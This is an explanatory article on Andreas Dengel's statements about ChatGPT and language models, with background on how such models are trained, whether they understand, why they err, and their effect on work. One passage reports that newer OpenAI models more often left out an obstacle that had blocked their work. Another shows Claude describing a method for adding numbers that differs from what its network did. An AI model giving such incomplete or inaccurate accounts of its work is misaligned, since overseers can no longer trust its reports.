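# Andreas Dengel on ChatGPT and large language models in German media

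## Who Andreas Dengel is and where he spoke about ChatGPT

Andreas Dengel is a German computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence (AI). He holds a chair at the university in Kaiserslautern, in the south-western state of Rhineland-Palatinate, and heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) site there. On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on large language models, which are neural networks that can write because they have learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Over the following two years German media asked many computer scientists much the same questions about what such systems can do, whether they understand anything, how far to trust them, and what they mean for schools and jobs.

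Dengel was an obvious person to ask about ChatGPT, but his answers are hard to find. Two of his dated contributions from December 2022 to the end of 2024 are easy to trace, an article for doctors and a quotation in a press release, and neither is about ChatGPT. He is not the Andreas (or Andy) Dengel of Goethe University Frankfurt, who gives talks on AI in schools. His career and the institute he helps run are much better documented, and they affect how to interpret his few recorded statements.

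### A career in machines that read

Dengel studied computer science in Kaiserslautern from 1980 to 1986, with a minor in economics, and received his doctorate from the University of Stuttgart in 1989. He worked at IBM and Siemens and was a guest at Xerox PARC, a research laboratory in California. In 1993, according to DFKI's *Prof. Dr. Prof. h.c. Andreas Dengel*, he took up the chair in artificial intelligence in Kaiserslautern and became a scientific director at DFKI. He has led DFKI's Kaiserslautern site since 2008 and has held the title of executive director since 2020.

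Dengel specialises in document analysis, which means getting a computer to extract usable information from a page. A computer initially receives a scanned letter as a grid of light and dark dots. A program has to find the blocks of text, recognise the characters, and work out which string is the sender's name, which is the date and which is the amount due. Companies that handle thousands of invoices a day will pay for this, and Dengel sold the technology himself as managing partner, from 1998 to 2001, of the firms that became Insiders Technologies. In 2019 a jury working for the federal research ministry chose him as one of the most influential scientists in fifty years of German AI for his work on document analysis.

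That background is close to language models, but it is not in building them. DFKI lists his fields as machine learning, pattern recognition, quantified learning, data mining, semantic technologies and document analysis. Text generation is not on the list, and DFKI has other departments for language technology. Dengel did start the institute's competence centre for deep learning, which he heads. Deep learning is the technique of training many-layered neural networks, and ChatGPT is based on it. On ChatGPT, he is best seen as a well-informed expert from a related field. He knows from decades of practice how neural networks behave and where they fail, but his own systems mostly extracted information from texts that people had written.

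On the page *Prof. Dr. Prof. h.c. Andreas Dengel* at RPTU (the university's current abbreviation), his chair describes the aim of AI as solving problems by imitating human problem-solving behaviour. This definition is modest because it concerns what a machine does and sets no condition about what, if anything, goes on inside it. The page is undated, so it can't count as a comment on ChatGPT.

The one dated sign of his general attitude before ChatGPT comes from Table.Media's *Andreas Dengel* (2021), a profile that the German specialist news outlet published on 19 October 2021, thirteen months before OpenAI's release. Its headline has him warning readers not to overestimate artificial intelligence. The opening goes back to 1985 and a dissertation for Siemens on computers that analyse scanned documents and pick out the relevant content. The profile calls this his eureka moment, because the software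 could do what in humans "we would call 'reading'". (The date is loose. By DFKI's account he finished his first degree only in 1986.)

That headline is limited evidence of Dengel's views, because editors usually write headlines and this one doesn't specify what he thought people were overestimating. It could have been the systems of 2021, the speed of progress, or the whole idea of a thinking machine, and ChatGPT would have been a different test of each position. Still, the headline is a public record of caution from a man whose institute stood to gain from enthusiasm.

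### DFKI and its interest in public support

DFKI, founded in 1988 and headquartered in Kaiserslautern, is a non-profit public-private partnership, a company in which governments and private firms work together. In September 2023 it had about 1,200 employees in 27 research areas at five sites, according to *Aktueller Stand und Forschung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz in Rheinland-Pfalz* (Schweitzer, 2023), the speaking notes that Rhineland-Palatinate's digital minister prepared for a state parliamentary committee.

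DFKI gets its funding from public grants and from development contracts with industry. The federal research ministry and five states, including Rhineland-Palatinate, sit on its supervisory board alongside several technology companies. Dengel has brought in more than €100 million in outside research funding over his career.

His public office is part of the same network of support. In September 2020, Malu Dreyer, then premier of Rhineland-Palatinate, presented an AI agenda for the state, and the state government made Dengel its AI Ambassador the same month. Under the agenda, the state promised up to ten AI professorships, and by September 2023 it had allocated eight, three of them to Dengel's university. Schweitzer also lists about €3.7 million for five research training groups and €750,000 for an alliance of the state's universities. Outside the agenda, the state science ministry gave DFKI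 in Kaiserslautern €760,000 in early 2023 for computers to train increasingly complex models. In a more recent agreement, DFKI and the state's digital ministry committed to developing AI software and demonstrating it in the state administration. Dengel appears beside the minister in the photograph of the signing.

None of this is improper or unusual for a German research director, but it gives him an interest that readers should keep in mind. An institute that depends on grants and contracts does better when voters and ministers think AI is important, useful and safe enough to buy. It can also benefit from caution, because AI research has lost funding before, after its advocates promised too much. So a warning against overestimating AI may also serve his interest. When he calls for public trust in AI, the message clearly serves his interest, so it needs support beyond his authority.

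### How a language model writes

Most of the German argument about ChatGPT was over how to interpret a fairly simple procedure. Henning Wachsmuth, a computational linguist in Hannover, briefly describes it in *How impressively ChatGPT works is still astonishing even to me*, an interview for TRR 318, a research centre on explainable AI. The model has learned from billions of texts which words typically follow one another. It takes what a person types as context and responds with likely next words.

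A program first splits the text into pieces called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model then gives each token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands, a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the program picks a special token that marks the end.

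Take the beginning "Der Brief" ("The letter"). The probabilities below are invented, and a real model would spread them over far more candidates.

| Text so far | Possible next pieces (invented probabilities) | Pick |
|---|---|---|
| Der Brief | ist 0.40; kam 0.25; träger 0.15; liegt 0.10; all others 0.10 | träger |
| Der Briefträger | klingelt 0.35; kommt 0.30; bringt 0.20; all others 0.15 | kommt |
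| Der Briefträger kommt | heute 0.30; full stop 0.25; nicht 0.20; all others 0.25 | full stop |

The result is "Der Briefträger kommt." ("The postman is coming.") The program did not take the most probable piece in any of the three steps. Chatbots usually pick each piece at random according to the probabilities, so a piece with a probability of 0.15 comes up about fifteen times in a hundred. This is why the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how likely the program is to pick less probable pieces. At the lowest setting it always takes the most probable one, and the sentence would have begun "Der Brief ist". The first pick also changed the subject from a letter to the person who carries it, and every later probability depended on that.

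The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the single steps: 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.25, or about 1.1 per cent. In general, for pieces x₁ to xₙ,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where the upright bar means "given". All the model's skill lies in those conditional probabilities. It gets them by training. Engineers show the network a real text, let it predict each next piece, and charge it a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that really came next. If the real text went on with "ist", the penalty in the example would be −ln 0.40, about 0.92. Had it gone on with "träger", the penalty would be −ln 0.15, about 1.90. The training program then shifts the network's internal numbers slightly so that the penalty falls, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

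To predict the next word well across billions of texts, a network has to learn grammar, many facts, and common patterns of argument, because all of these affect which word comes next. Experts disagree about whether this amounts to understanding. The basic prediction loop has no step that checks whether a statement is true, so the network can produce fluent false statements, which researchers call hallucinations.

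A model that has had only this training continues text rather than answering people. Given a question, it may well produce three more questions, as in an exam paper. OpenAI used human feedback to turn such a model into ChatGPT in three stages. First, people wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained the model on them. Next, the model produced several answers to the same request, people ranked them, and a second network, the reward model, learned from the rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

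Acatech's *Generative AI and ChatGPT*, dated 22 March 2023, attributes the difference between ChatGPT and its predecessors to this feedback. Dengel joined acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, in 2021. ChatGPT still generates text piece by piece, but the training has changed the probabilities of the possible next pieces. The training rewards the answers that people prefer when they compare them, so it favors true answers only as far as those people can tell true from false.

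### The dated record

Only two of Dengel's public statements from between December 2022 and December 2024 are readily traceable. The first is *Künstliche Intelligenz und Deep-Learning in der Medizin* (Dengel, 2023), a short piece in the journal for the state's physicians. The second consists of two quoted sentences in *Mission KI* (acatech, 2023), a press release about a federal AI programme.

| Date | Outlet | Format | Subject | What is available |
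|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 (issue 05/23) | Ärzteblatt Rheinland-Pfalz | Two-page article under his name | Potential of machine learning and deep learning in medicine | Catalogue entry with a one-sentence summary |
| 24 November 2023 | Press release from acatech, through the science news service idw | Two quoted sentences | Public trust in AI and methods for testing its quality | Both quotations, in full |

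The medical article appeared about half a year after ChatGPT's release, when German media were covering chatbots heavily. The catalogue summary mentions only the potential of machine learning and deep learning in medicine. Much of the work in this wide field involves sorting or measuring things, such as marking a suspicious patch on a scan, so it would be wrong to read the article as a verdict on chatbots.

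According to the press release, Mission KI was a project of acatech and the federal digital ministry, with €32 million of federal money. A consortium that included the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, the consultancy PwC and TÜV AI Lab was to develop common quality standards for AI and a voluntary seal of approval based on them. The stated reason was that AI is a black box for many people and it often remains unclear how a system reaches its results. The programme also chose Berlin and Kaiserslautern as the sites of two AI centres. The Kaiserslautern centre would work with DFKI and give start-ups and established companies a place to try out AI and ways of testing it.

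The aims Dengel sets out there are to make leading research vivid and comprehensible, to show what AI could be used for, and to hold a discussion with all parts of society, so as to build broad trust in what he calls an important key technology. He also looks forward to "systematically" developing quality assurance methods with the programme's partners and making them fit for practical use.

Press-release quotations are weak evidence. They tend to be polished, nobody asks a follow-up question, and here the speaker's own institute was about to gain a publicly funded centre. Still, he says in the second sentence that AI applications need systematic methods of quality assurance, and that these have yet to be developed. This implies that a buyer in late 2023 could not simply assume that a given product was sound, which fits the 2021 warning. But he is speaking of AI applications in general, and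 a test that suits a camera on a production line may be little use for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

Other people in Germany explained ChatGPT in texts dated to those months. Besides acatech's, these include Albrecht (2023), *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung*, a background paper of 21 April 2023 from the office that advises the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on the effects of technology. Such texts are good evidence of what a German reader could learn at the time, but neither they nor anything his DFKI colleagues said is evidence of what Dengel thought.

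Web searches that pair his name with SWR, the regional public broadcaster, or with the daily newspaper Die Rheinpfalz turn up no dated remark of his on ChatGPT. He may well have said more, since radio and television interviews often disappear from the open web. It is unclear whether he discussed it on ZDF or Deutschlandfunk, on a talk show, with the news agency dpa or in the ARD podcast "KI und jetzt?". DFKI's page on its media coverage would be a sensible place to look first. No dated source found so far quotes him on whether language models understand, how often they err, or how they will affect schools and jobs.

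## Dengel on what language models can do, whether they understand and when they err

Dengel did not explain at any length what he thinks current AI can and cannot do until the summer of 2026. On 25 July, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", according to the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so quickly that people can no longer follow. In *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, an opinion piece on DFKI's website, Dengel replied that the singularity was "a long-term possibility, not an imminent reality". The page is undated, but he mentions European rules in force since August 2026, so he probably finished it that month or later.

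The piece appeared nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, so it is poor evidence of what he thought in 2023. He writes mostly about "AI" rather than language models, but he clearly includes them, because he is responding to the maker of ChatGPT and his examples include systems that write software and talk about ethics.

### What he credits the systems with

In the 2026 piece, Dengel says that AI writes software, supports research, analyses data and helps develop drugs, and that "in many tasks, it is faster and more productive than humans". Near the end, he considers whether AI will become more intelligent than people and answers that, depending on the perspective, "it already is in many respects – or soon will be".

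That is a large concession from Dengel, who appeared in Table.Media in 2021 under a warning not to overestimate AI. He may not have changed his mind, though, because he defines intelligence narrowly, as finding the best solution for a given goal. A machine can beat people at that through performance alone. He uses "wisdom" for asking whether the goal is the right one, what side effects it might have and how to balance different people's interests, and he does not credit machines with it.

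He gave a more concrete example in November 2025, in a joint interview with DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, in *KI als Transformator*, an issue of the institute's magazine. Asked about AI's potential, Dengel chose the search for new uses for approved medicines. "NLP erschließt unstrukturierte Texte" ("NLP opens up unstructured texts"), he said, referring to natural language processing. Machine learning then looks for hidden patterns, and simulations test how a drug interacts with a protein. He says nothing about chatbots. The language software here extracts information from publications for other programs to use, which is much the same job as that of the document systems on which he built his career.

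His only traceable remark that names generative AI may be older. *Investment in innovation*, an undated DFKI press release, announces €605,000 in state funding for GPU4GenAI, a project that pays for new high-performance computers. Dengel says the project will strengthen DFKI's deep learning data centre, "especially with regard to the increasing demand from generative AI". The wording suggests a date after ChatGPT's release. But he is talking about demand for computing power, which doesn't show what he thinks of the technology. The release also includes a line about deep learning sometimes outperforming the human brain, but it is outside his quotation and so isn't his.

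The best evidence for his claims about ability comes from mathematics, and most of it appeared after he wrote. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the proof passed Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed logical rules. On 4 December an internal OpenAI model produced a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. Its main result is also proved in Lean, according to GeekRadar (2026) in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. Neither answer was known before, so the AI cannot have copied them.

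These results also challenge Dengel's claim that "humans remain the innovation engine". He is talking mainly about AI itself, where people develop better systems that then help people build the next ones. Proofs in topology do not contradict that. But by the end of 2026, the claim was hard to defend as a general statement about where new ideas come from.

### What he says they lack

Dengel says that AI does not keep learning, has no "robust world understanding", does not think in terms of cause and effect, and does not retain what it experiences. He lists these four gaps in a single sentence and does not argue for any of them.

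The argument is strongest for continuous learning and lasting experience, which are nearly the same point. Training sets a network's internal numbers, and conversations after that don't normally change them. A chatbot can use what a person told it ten minutes ago because the earlier text is still part of its input. Developers can also save notes from one conversation and feed them into the next, which is useful, but the notes are more like a diary than a memory. The experts in the University of Sydney article made the same objection to Altman that week, saying that AI cannot yet learn while it is being used.

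Dengel's point about world understanding depends a lot on the word "robust". Berglund and colleagues (2023) give a good example of understanding that is not robust in *The Reversal Curse*. When they asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to name the parents of celebrities, it was right 79 per cent of the time. When they asked it to name the celebrity child of a given parent, it was right only 33 per cent of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but had trouble naming her son. A person would treat these as one fact, but training a model to predict the next word makes a name more likely after a certain beginning and need not help the model recall the same fact in reverse. This supports Dengel's point for the models of 2023, but it cannot show that models three generations later still have the same weakness.

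Whether language models can think causally is harder to judge. Someone who only observes that two things go together can't tell whether one causes the other or a third thing causes both, and a network that learns from text never intervenes in the world to find out. But people have written down many experiments and explanations, and a model can pick up causal knowledge from them second-hand, as most people do with medicine. Models that run programs can also change something and see what happens. Calling causal thinking simply "missing" therefore goes too far. In an August briefing by the Science Media Center (2025), a German service that connects journalists with scientists, one expert remarked that even the people who train these systems usually don't know exactly what the systems can and cannot do. That is a reason to distrust any short list of missing abilities, including Dengel's.

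Dengel's remedy is to combine AI with world models, knowledge graphs, physical knowledge and explicit descriptions of social norms. A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links, for example from a drug to the protein it blocks and from the protein to a disease. If a program recommends the drug, it can show the links it followed, and a doctor can look up each one. In a language model, the same fact is spread over a huge number of internal values, so there is no entry to look up. But a knowledge graph contains only what people have put into it, including their mistakes.

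Dengel's own teams build such graphs. DFKI describes one, made with a spin-off company, that contains hundreds of millions of links between genes, proteins, drugs and diseases. Dengel points out in his piece that Altman is a businessman as well as a researcher, with a stock market listing ahead. That is a fair point, and a milder version of it applies to Dengel, as a research director who recommends his own speciality.

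### Whether they understand

In 2026 Dengel said that AI systems develop "no independent understanding of decisions and their effects on humans". He said they can discuss ethics, name risks and summarise moral arguments, but they do not experience the consequences of what they do, and they base their assessments on "statistical patterns and prescribed goals". He has not said, in any traceable source, that language models fail to understand language.

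Dengel uses "understanding" in two senses here. Robust world understanding is the functional sense, meaning that a system can correctly apply what it has learned to a new situation, and tests can measure this. Experiencing consequences belongs to a stronger sense that requires contact with the world, and exam results cannot show whether a system has it. The best argument for his claim in this stronger sense is that a doctor who prescribes the wrong dose may see the patient suffer, answer to the family and lose the right to practise, while a model that recommends the same dose goes on to its next answer unaffected.

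Two linguists in Passau, Johann-Mattis List and Christian Bentz, disagree over the same ambiguity in the University of Passau's *Machines with a pinch of common sense?* A person at a kitchen table asks a robot equipped with a language model to pass the salt, and it does. Bentz says the robot understood the request, and List says it didn't. Bentz is right in the functional sense, at least about this request, because the robot did what the speaker wanted. List's answer depends on a standard of understanding that passing the salt does not meet.

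Dengel refers to statistical patterns but doesn't argue that learning from text alone rules out understanding. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who works at Saarland University in Germany, do argue this in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as the observable marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They claim that a system trained only on form cannot learn that relation.

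They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands and linked by an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it excels at spotting patterns and learns to predict how one islander, B, will reply to the other, A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can still reply with the kind of praise B used to send. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to defend herself with them. The octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot send a useful answer.

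This no longer holds as a prediction about behaviour. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, a plea for help against a bear, it produced nonsense. Current chatbots give sensible advice. One reason is that the octopus overheard only two people, whereas a language model has learned from billions of texts in which people describe bears, sticks and emergencies.

Looking inside a model gives a stronger reply. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced parts of the network with an approximation whose individual components often correspond to recognisable concepts, then traced how these components influenced one another. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated components for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced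 the Texas components with ones for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model also planned rhymes. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", it activated "rabbit" before writing any of the next line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line, which ended in "habit".

The researchers report that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even so, a store of memorised phrases would not react this way to a swapped state. The phrase "statistical patterns" describes how the model learned, but it is misleading as a description of everything it learned. SciLogs' *The Dawn of Generative AI* covers a panel at which a speaker named Arora argued against the idea that such models are "stochastic parrots", which merely recombine scraps of text. Arora said that the best models show composition, and that this can be proved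 mathematically. As an illustration, five skills can be chosen from 1,000 in about 8 trillion ways, so a model that can handle most such combinations on request can't have seen them all in training.

Bender and Koller could accept all of this and still hold their position, because a network can connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin without having had contact with those places. The disagreement is about what meaning consists of. If much of it lies in how concepts relate to one another, a system can learn much of it from text, but internal structure is not enough if a word has meaning only through a tie to things and intentions outside language.

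The proofs of 2026 don't resolve this. They are excellent evidence of functional understanding, because the models applied what they had learned to problems that nobody had solved. But Lean checks only a proof's form. Writing a proof about a four-dimensional sphere doesn't require experience of such a sphere, and no mathematician has that experience either. A learner confined to symbols is therefore at the smallest disadvantage in mathematics. The evidence of 2025 and 2026 has weakened Dengel's case that the models lack world understanding, but it has barely affected his point that machines do not experience consequences.

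### When they err, and who should check

No traceable statement by Dengel deals with hallucination. Wenke (2026), in *Erklärbare KI*, quotes examples from Rolf Drechsler, who heads a DFKI research department in Bremen, of an invented book and a scientific reference that does not exist. It is not known whether Dengel would describe the problem the same way.

Dengel told DFKI's magazine in November 2025, "Gerade in der Medizin ist Transparenz zentral" ("In medicine especially, transparency is central"). In his view, an AI system must be able to explain why it recommends a treatment or drug and which side effects to expect, and it has real value only if doctors can follow its decisions. A doctor who sees the reasons for a recommendation may notice that one of them is wrong for the patient.

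A language model's explanation, however, may be good without being true. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude add 36 and 59. Inside the network, one pathway approximated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When Claude was asked how it had done this, its reply described the school method of carrying the one. A doctor could follow an explanation like that and learn nothing about how the program reached its answer. Dengel's knowledge graphs would help here if the program actually uses the links it displays.

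In 2026 Dengel added that perhaps AI should not try to deliver the one optimal answer, and that a system that "quantifies uncertainties" and leaves the decision to people or democratic institutions would be more valuable. He is referring to conflicts between social goals, such as efficiency and fairness. But the idea applies equally to factual questions, where the usual way of testing language models works against it.

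In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) trace some errors to basic training. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the researchers calculate that a model with only this training will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most of the tests developers use to compare models discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance.

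Suppose a guess has a 25 per cent chance of being right. On such a test it scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25 on average, and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing always pays. If each wrong answer costs a point, the same guess scores 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5, and it's better to abstain. In general, with a chance p of being right and a penalty c for being wrong, guessing pays only when

p − (1 − p) × c > 0, that is, when p > c / (1 + c).

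If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, it makes sense to answer only when more than 50 per cent confident, and a three-point penalty raises that threshold to 75 per cent. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it.

In September 2025, OpenAI published figures with the paper showing the effect on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. The last two columns give the results of the sum above.

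| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 0.24 | −0.51 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 0.22 | −0.04 |

Under the usual scoring, the older o4-mini scores higher, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers. Everyday questions are easier, but error rates on them were not small either. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports significant problems in 45 per cent of answers to questions about the news and major errors of accuracy, such as invented or outdated details, in 20 per cent. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters, including ARD, ZDF and Deutsche Welle, checked about 3,000 answers from four assistants, including ChatGPT. Developers have since replaced the models in both measurements, so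 the rates at the end of 2026 may well be lower.

Newer models can also mislead by leaving things out. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two models did about as well as their predecessor on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool reduce the problem substantially. Such an omission is harder to catch than an invented book title, because every sentence in the model's report may be true. Dengel's requirement that a person be able to follow how a system reached its result fits this case better than a fact-check does.

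Iryna Gurevych, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Darmstadt, reached similar practical advice in a different way. With Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath, she led a study of whether language models develop complex reasoning on their own as they grow. They found no evidence of the kind of reasoning that people had linked to certain threats, and concluded that the learning process can be controlled well. In the university's announcement, distributed by idw, she added that it is probably a mistake to rely on a model to interpret and carry out complex tasks without help. Her doubts about reasoning look dated after the mathematical results of 2026, but her warning about unaided use has held up better. That warning is also more useful to ChatGPT users than anything traceable from Dengel, whose demands are addressed to the people who build and regulate such systems.

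## Dengel on education and work

Dengel's traceable remarks focus much more on how firms and public offices should adopt AI than on how it will affect their employees, and they hardly mention schools. No statement by him from 2022 to 2024 about ChatGPT in classrooms or about jobs has been found. The traceable remarks begin in November 2023, and most are recommendations.

| Date and occasion | What he describes | What he recommends or plans |
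|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2023, Mission KI | AI as an important key technology | Show people what AI can do, discuss it with all parts of society, develop quality checks |
| Undated, agreement with Rhineland-Palatinate | Nothing about work | Build AI software for the state administration, demonstrate its benefits, document the findings |
| November 2025, DFKI magazine | AI finding new uses for approved drugs | Start from users' real problems, run joint projects, train specialists |
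| Probably August 2026 or later, opinion piece | AI "changing knowledge work radically" | Leave decisions to people or democratic institutions, under rules that secure human control |

In the descriptions, Dengel makes no forecast about jobs and does not say how many are at risk, which occupations will shrink or when.

### Why he wants people to keep the decisions

In the 2026 piece, Dengel says people are now experiencing something "more akin to an economic upheaval" than to a singularity. His examples are all tasks, such as writing software and analysing data, and he doesn't say whether firms will need fewer programmers or analysts as a result. He is clearer that people should make the decisions, and gives two arguments for this.

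Dengel says AI systems do not bear responsibility. He warns that an agent built for efficiency can make excellent local decisions and still push society in a bad direction. For example, if a purchasing program always picks the cheapest supplier, each order may be sensible, yet after a year the firm may depend on a single factory with terrible working conditions. A manager responsible for the whole purchasing policy has a reason to notice this, but the program will not account for it unless someone has made it part of the goal.

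His other argument is that people disagree. Companies see opportunities, he writes, while researchers see uncertainties and lawyers see risks. This disagreement slows decisions but protects a society from going wrong all at once. A calculation with invented numbers shows why he may be right. If three reviewers each miss a flaw 20 per cent of the time, independently, all three miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of cases. Three copies of one model with the same error rate, which all overlook the same flaws, miss it in 20 per cent of cases. Real colleagues share training and prejudices, so their advantage is smaller, but they still have one.

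Both arguments are about what ought to happen. A firm that cuts two of its three reviewers saves their salaries, but if many firms then make the same mistake, much of the harm falls on other people. Dengel's remedy is regulation that ensures transparency, responsibility and human control, and he credits the EU's AI Act with providing clear rules since August 2026. In November 2025, an article on biomedicine in his institute's magazine complained that uneven regulation, "etwa im europäischen AI Act" ("for instance in the European AI Act"), was unsettling companies. The article quotes Dengel, but the complaint is not in his quotations, so it doesn't show that he changed his mind.

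### Assistance in his own projects

In the November 2025 interview with Antonio Krüger in DFKI's magazine, Dengel argued that real innovation happens only when researchers understand the real problems and the setting in which they arise, so close contact with users is central to the institute's work. In its "transfer labs", employees of a partner organisation join a DFKI research team and build prototypes with it, using the partner's data in a protected environment. Dengel mentioned systems for observing cell cultures, for forensics and for security in finance. He was asking firms for staff time and problems worth solving, and he wanted visible results in return. Neither he nor Krüger discussed what happens to employees once a prototype works.

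The Yield Consortium, a farming project, best illustrates what he has in mind. Its model predicts crop yields months ahead, using data on weather, soil, terrain and past harvests, and images from European satellites that photograph the Earth's land every five days. In tests on American wheat, the forecasts were more than 90 per cent accurate. Dengel says in DFKI's *AI as a Transformer*, the English edition of the magazine, that such forecasts give farmers and everyone else in the supply chain "far more planning certainty".

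The forecast only assists the farmer, who still decides what to sow and when to sell, but with more information. At Munich Re, the reinsurance company that is also a partner, it could take over some work, because insurers already pay people to estimate crop risks. In either case, a model that analyses satellite images is poor evidence of how chatbots affect office work.

The agreement with Rhineland-Palatinate comes closer to office work. It dates from July 2024 at the earliest, since the press release names Dörte Schall as digital minister and she took office that month. It runs for three years initially, and DFKI quotes Dengel on two aims: to demonstrate "the performance and benefits" of new AI software in the state administration, and to document practical findings so that others can understand and reproduce them. The second aim is more useful, because setting out to demonstrate benefits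 partly assumes the result, while careful records could also show that an official spent longer correcting a draft than writing one would have taken.

Well before then, the state government had said that it did not expect AI to replace journalists, though it could take over single tasks from them. State secretary Raab (2023) set out this position in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Journalismus*, speaking notes for a parliamentary committee. Raab gave the example of software that transcribes interviews, which leaves reporters time for more creative work, though people must still check the output. VRM, a Mainz publisher, was already using AI to transcribe recordings and label videos. The government also planned an academy to train specialists and laboratories to bring AI to small firms. Dengel was the state's AI Ambassador at the time, and his later remarks fit this programme well, but the notes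 give the government's position and don't fill the gap in the record of his own statements from 2023.

### What German data show

Three years after ChatGPT's release, German firms lagged behind consumers in using it. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation's *3 Jahre ChatGPT* reports that Germany had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any other European country. It also had the most users outside the United States of OpenAI's API, which lets programmers build the company's models into their own software. Yet companies were still experimenting with the technology more than using it strategically. Lack of access was evidently not what held them back, which supports Dengel's emphasis on joint projects. German employment figures from 2025 also show little about AI's effect on jobs, because many firms had not yet reorganised any work around it.

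In 2025 the IAB, the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, compared two model economies over 15 years, one with wider use of AI and one without. With AI, annual growth is 0.8 percentage points higher on average. The extra output adds up to €4.5 trillion, roughly what Germany now produces in a year. It comes mainly from savings on materials, more productive labour and new lines of business. The total number of jobs ends up about the same in both, but structural change affects some 1.6 million of them, as some industries need more workers and others fewer.

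That is about 3.5 per cent of Germany's roughly 46 million workers. Since total employment barely changes, the jobs lost and gained must roughly cancel out. A new job for a software engineer in Munich would still do little for a 55-year-old clerk who loses a job in Kaiserslautern. The projection is a scenario, and its results depend on how quickly its makers assumed AI would spread and improve. It broadly fits Dengel's word "upheaval", but it cannot show whether people stay in charge of their work, because total employment could stay stable whether AI assists most workers or replaces many who then find other jobs.

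### Does the person stay in charge?

Whether a person stays in charge depends partly on how often AI can finish a task alone. It also depends on how closely the results must be checked, because someone who has to check them all carefully may save little time even if most of them are good.

Take an invented example in which a task takes a researcher three hours, while briefing an AI agent and checking its result takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch, the researcher's expected time in hours is

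0.5 + (1 − p) × 3.

| Agent's success rate (invented) | Researcher's expected time | Time saved per task |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 15 minutes |
| 50% | 2.00 hours | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 1.10 hours | 114 minutes |

Doubling the success rate from 25 to 50 per cent quadruples the time saved, because checking takes the same amount of time. In general, handing over a task saves time when checking takes less than the success rate multiplied by the hours the task would otherwise take. This calculation assumes that the researcher notices every failure, which is optimistic because people can easily miss an obstacle that a model didn't mention.

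The best argument that AI will assist workers rather than replace them starts with the fact that when an agent gets a task wrong, somebody has to notice and decide what to do next. Somebody also has to choose the task, and Dengel's point about knowing the real problem is strongest here. In fields such as research, where there is always more worth doing, the hours saved can be used for more projects rather than to cut staff.

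The case for replacement starts from the same calculation, since the hours saved grow quickly as agents become more reliable. It doesn't require AI to do all the work. If an insurance office receives a fixed number of claims and each takes half as long, the office needs about half as many people, even if a person still signs every decision. Dengel's argument from responsibility requires someone to answer for each decision, but it doesn't require as many people as now, because one accountable lawyer can sign what five used to draft. His position is therefore weak reassurance about jobs, although he never offers it as reassurance.

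Even with the signature, human control could weaken as the systems get better, without anyone deciding to give it up. Someone who checks an agent that fails half the time will stay alert, but it is hard to read the hundredth report carefully when the previous ninety-nine were fine. Dengel wants AI to set out different perspectives and conflicts between goals, which would help because choosing between two options demands more attention than ticking a box.

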